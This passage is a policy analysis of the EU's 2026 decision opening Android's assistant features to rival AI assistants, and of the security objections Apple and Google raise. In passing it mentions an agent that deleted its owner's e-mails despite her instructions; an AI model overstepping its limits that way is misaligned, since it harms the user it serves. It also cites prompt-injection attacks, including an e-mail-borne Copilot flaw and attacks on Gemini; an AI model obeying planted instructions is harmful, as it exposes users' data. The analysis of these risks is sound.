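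The most important unknown for equal treatment is whether Siri AI would have to go through the agent under the same limits. If so, Apple would have a strong reason to make the agent fast and capable, but if not, any flaw in it would hurt only Apple's competitors. Apple also hasn't explained who would decide which data is too sensitive to share, or what Apple would learn about the requests people make to rivals.

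trend.at describes a further element of Apple's position. Other companies' models could answer users' requests but would not keep any data, much as Apple's own servers don't. Apple said in the summer that the Commission had not taken up this proposal but that it was still on the table. It would address the privacy of the request, not the risk that the model acts on a planted instruction.

### The decision on Android

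The Commission opened its case on Android on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. A public consultation followed and ended in May, according to the Brussels economics institute Bruegel (2026). The final decision came on 16 July. It is a "specification decision", which sets out what a company must do to comply without judging whether it has broken the law. It is binding and the courts can review it, but it carries no fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

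About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The Commission found that many of the functions that make an assistant useful, such as acting in other apps, were almost exclusively available to Gemini. Its draft would have opened them to "all apps", according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). The final version lets Google restrict five of the 11 features to certified assistants. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists them all:

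| Feature | What a rival assistant gets | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | A quick way to open it, with data about what the user is doing | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Activation by a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Centralised access to app data on the device | Search across data that apps share through AppSearch | Yes |
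| Context-aware intelligence | Unprompted suggestions, like those of Magic Cue | Yes |
| Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Declared actions in other apps (AppFunctions) | Yes |
| Screen automation | Screen control in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Control of settings such as Bluetooth and brightness | Yes |
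| System-level on-device models | Google's built-in models, with the same performance | No |
| On-device model implementation | The ability to run its own models on equal terms | No |
| Background execution | The ability to finish tasks while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on other companies' phones. It may not add unnecessary friction or reserve the features for the phone's default assistant. When Gemini gets a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time.

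The user has to consent to each kind of access. The app must also have chosen to share its stored data and declared actions. For screen control, the Commission's summary mentions only the user's consent. A bank or shop that objects to an assistant tapping through its app could then face the same conflict as the Chinese companies that blocked the Doubao phone.

The main deadlines are:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft terms for certification, on which other companies and the Commission can comment.
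- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each applicant must get an answer within four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: the measures take effect at the latest, with Android 18.
- 1 August 2028: several assistants must be able to listen for their own phrases at the same time, with Android 19.

### Who certifies the assistants

Certification can cover an assistant's privacy, security and integrity, but Google is not allowed to attach commercial conditions. Google and independent certifiers will carry out the assessments. The certification requirements quoted by Wolters Kluwer are vague. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In tests on recent models, attack success rates range from zero to more than half. "Adequately" could mean almost any point in that range, and Google will write the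 first draft of the definition.

Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant could cause serious and immediate harm. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

The analysis criticizes this as a reversal. In its 2025 Apple decision, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over who benefits from Article 6(7). Google may now screen competitors that want access to the five features that matter most to them, which let an assistant understand the user's situation and act on it. One explanation it offers is that the Commission now considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That would be a sensible reason for the change, since AI agents, unlike headphones, can follow instructions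 hidden in an e-mail.

Outsiders will also find it harder to monitor Google. The draft often required specific programming interfaces, which any developer could test, while the final text more often requires a result and lets Google choose the method. The draft would also have made Google supply a public version of every progress report. Now Google must automatically supply one only for the final report on each feature, and the Commission has to request public versions of the others. Rivals are the most likely to notice that an interface is slower for them than for Gemini, so giving them less information seems unwise.

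### Google's objections

Google welcomed certification in principle but objected to how it will work. In August, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two heads of Android security, set out three main complaints in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*.

The first concerns ambient data, which any app can request without certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that malware makers want continuous, hidden access to the microphone and screen. The Commission answers that rivals get this access only under the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google. But those conditions don't address what an untrustworthy company does with the data afterwards. The list is also hard to defend because an assistant needs certification to make suggestions based on the screen but not to receive the screen's contents.

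They also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and grant any app powers such as screen control. Scammers who talk people through their phone's settings could exploit this, and the experiments on permission prompts support this concern. However, Android users can already grant similar powers to accessibility services, so the decision would add a second route to a known danger.

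Their third complaint is that independent certifiers could approve an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Google wants the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. The complaint seems overstated if Wolters Kluwer reads the decision correctly, because Google already chooses the certifiers and can suspend an assistant or revoke its certification, though it cannot veto individual approvals.

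Kleidermacher and Liderman cite fraud figures to support their case. They put the world's annual scam losses at roughly 1% of global economic output and also at $442 billion, which is closer to 0.4%. Either figure shows that criminals target phone users, but not how much a rival assistant would add to the problem.

Twelve outside experts signed the post. About half work for companies that test or certify products, including NCC Group, which Google had paid to review its Private AI Compute servers. This makes their support weaker evidence than a study of the measures would be, though they may still be right.

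### Apple's objections

Apple's response in May concerned the draft, and the Commission has since answered some of its points in the final decision. Apple acknowledges that the measures don't bind it, but fears the Commission will read Article 6(7) the same way for iOS.

Apple's first objection is to a draft requirement that would have let an app decide for itself whether it had heard its wake phrase and when to stop recording. In 2017, a Burger King commercial deliberately set off viewers' Google speakers by asking about a hamburger. If several assistants listen at once, each will have its own false activations, and the recordings will go to several companies instead of one. The final decision keeps the requirement but postpones it to 2028. Apple also argues that Google doesn't let several assistants listen at once for its own services, so an equal-access rule can't require it. This is a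 serious legal argument that a court may have to settle.

Apple warns that notifications, contacts and text messages can reveal a person's health, religion or finances. Even the list of installed apps can identify an individual. Apple also describes a phishing attack in which a malicious assistant, opened over a banking app, displays a false login page. Such overlays are well known, and Apple cites a 2022 banking trojan that used them to imitate more than 1,000 banks' apps. With an assistant, though, the victim would first have to install the malicious one and then open it while using the bank's app.

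On actions, Apple argues that the draft would break the isolation between apps, so that malware in one could reach all the others. It cites SharkBot, which used Android's accessibility features to read security codes and make bank transfers, and the agent that deleted its owner's e-mails despite her instructions. After the consultation, the Commission added the possibility of certification for declared actions, screen control and system settings, which addresses much of Apple's concern.

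Apple also sees a conflict with two other European laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to limit "attack surfaces", the points where an attacker could get in, and to process only necessary data. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks. The Commission replies that Europe's privacy and security laws continue to apply alongside the DMA. The two laws seem to be in tension with the DMA but not to contradict it. A duty to limit attack surfaces doesn't forbid every new interface, and Gemini's own access is an attack surface too. It is also unclear how the AI Act's duties for powerful models would apply to an operating system's permissions.

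Finally, Apple calls relying on users' consent an abdication, citing the experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people shared too much with an assistant. The finding is sound, but it applies equally to the permission prompts on an iPhone.

### Which security claims stand up

Good evidence supports several of Apple's and Google's claims, whatever their motives for making them. Assistants wake by mistake, malware abuses overlays and screen control, and people approve requests they should refuse. Each additional company that receives a user's messages can also lose or misuse them.

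The evidence on prompt injection is just as solid, but it doesn't show that the platform makers' own assistants are any safer. Apple cites a competition in which attackers misled all 13 models tested, and a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious e-mail steal data. Microsoft, like Apple, makes an operating system. The attacks by Nassi and colleagues worked on Gemini, which already had the kind of access that rivals now want. These cases support strict controls on every assistant with deep access, not just on those of rivals.

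The weakest claim is that platform makers have better incentives than other companies. Apple argues that the maker of an operating system acts as a steward for its users, while an app developer may want to profit from their data. This is partly true, because a platform's reputation suffers when any app misbehaves. But Google earns most of its money from advertising, and the version of Recall that Microsoft first announced kept unencrypted records of everything on the screen. The Commission's earlier objection also applies, since nobody can verify a company's claim to be trustworthy.

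Some of Apple's other arguments are openly commercial. It complains of "free-riding" on technology that cost billions of dollars and says the draft ignored Google's intellectual property. These concerns may be legitimate, but they are unrelated to safety.

Apple and Google already accept similar access in other settings. Mac users can permit an outside program to record the screen and control other apps, and Apple still released Siri AI on European Macs. Apple can fairly answer that people carry their phones everywhere and that the Mac is less secure. In 2021 its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified in court that the amount of malware on the Mac was unacceptable. Google accepts that device makers may give outside assistants deep access after vetting them, so it objects less to the access than to losing control over who gets it.

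### Four possible gatekeepers

Whoever decides which assistants get deep access has to be competent, quick and fair. None of the candidates is all three.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Can detect attacks across many devices and cut off an assistant quickly | Competes with the companies it judges |
| Independent certifier | Can put all assistants through the same tests | Tests one version at one time |
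| Regulator | Can compel the platform owner to give access | Needs months to act |
| User | Knows which companies they trust and what they want done | Can't judge technical risk and may be under a scammer's influence |

Certification is less reliable for AI than for most products because a company can replace the model on its servers the day after passing the test, as developers once altered Alexa skills after Amazon had approved them. A certificate would need to name the model version it covers and expire when the company makes a major change. Attestation could prove which version is running, but only for companies that use protected servers.

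Certification also doesn't establish that any particular message is safe. An assistant that resists 99.8% of attacks might pass easily and still send one customer's door code to a burglar. Catching such a failure requires a check when the assistant acts, and on a phone only the platform owner can make every assistant go through one. This is the strongest argument for something like the Trusted System Agent. Such a check doesn't require the platform owner to decide which competitors may enter the market.

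EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, suggests taking that decision away from the platform owner. Every assistant would get ordinary access to apps, but deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. The criteria would come from public law instead of Google. Timing is a problem, because most of that Act's duties apply only from December 2027, four months after Google has to open Android. The Act's general requirements for digital products also don't test how well a model resists planted instructions.

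These powers could be divided among several parties. Only the platform owner can act fast enough to suspend an assistant during an attack, but a suspension could expire after a few days unless an outside body confirms it. Independent certifiers could decide which assistants qualify, using published tests with fixed pass marks. The regulator could set the procedure and hear complaints about unequal treatment. Users would choose among the assistants that passed. If users can also admit others, a one-day wait before the permission takes effect would thwart a scammer on the phone with them, although the Commission might consider the wait unnecessary friction.

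A simple test of any of these rules is whether the platform's own assistant must meet it. The April draft would have required any vetting to apply equally to all developers, including Google. Apple called this a "false equivalence", arguing that a platform's own components undergo continuous auditing that an unknown developer's app does not. If that is right, Gemini should pass an outside test easily. Google's draft terms, due on 1 February 2027, will show whether it is willing to set a standard that Gemini must also meet.
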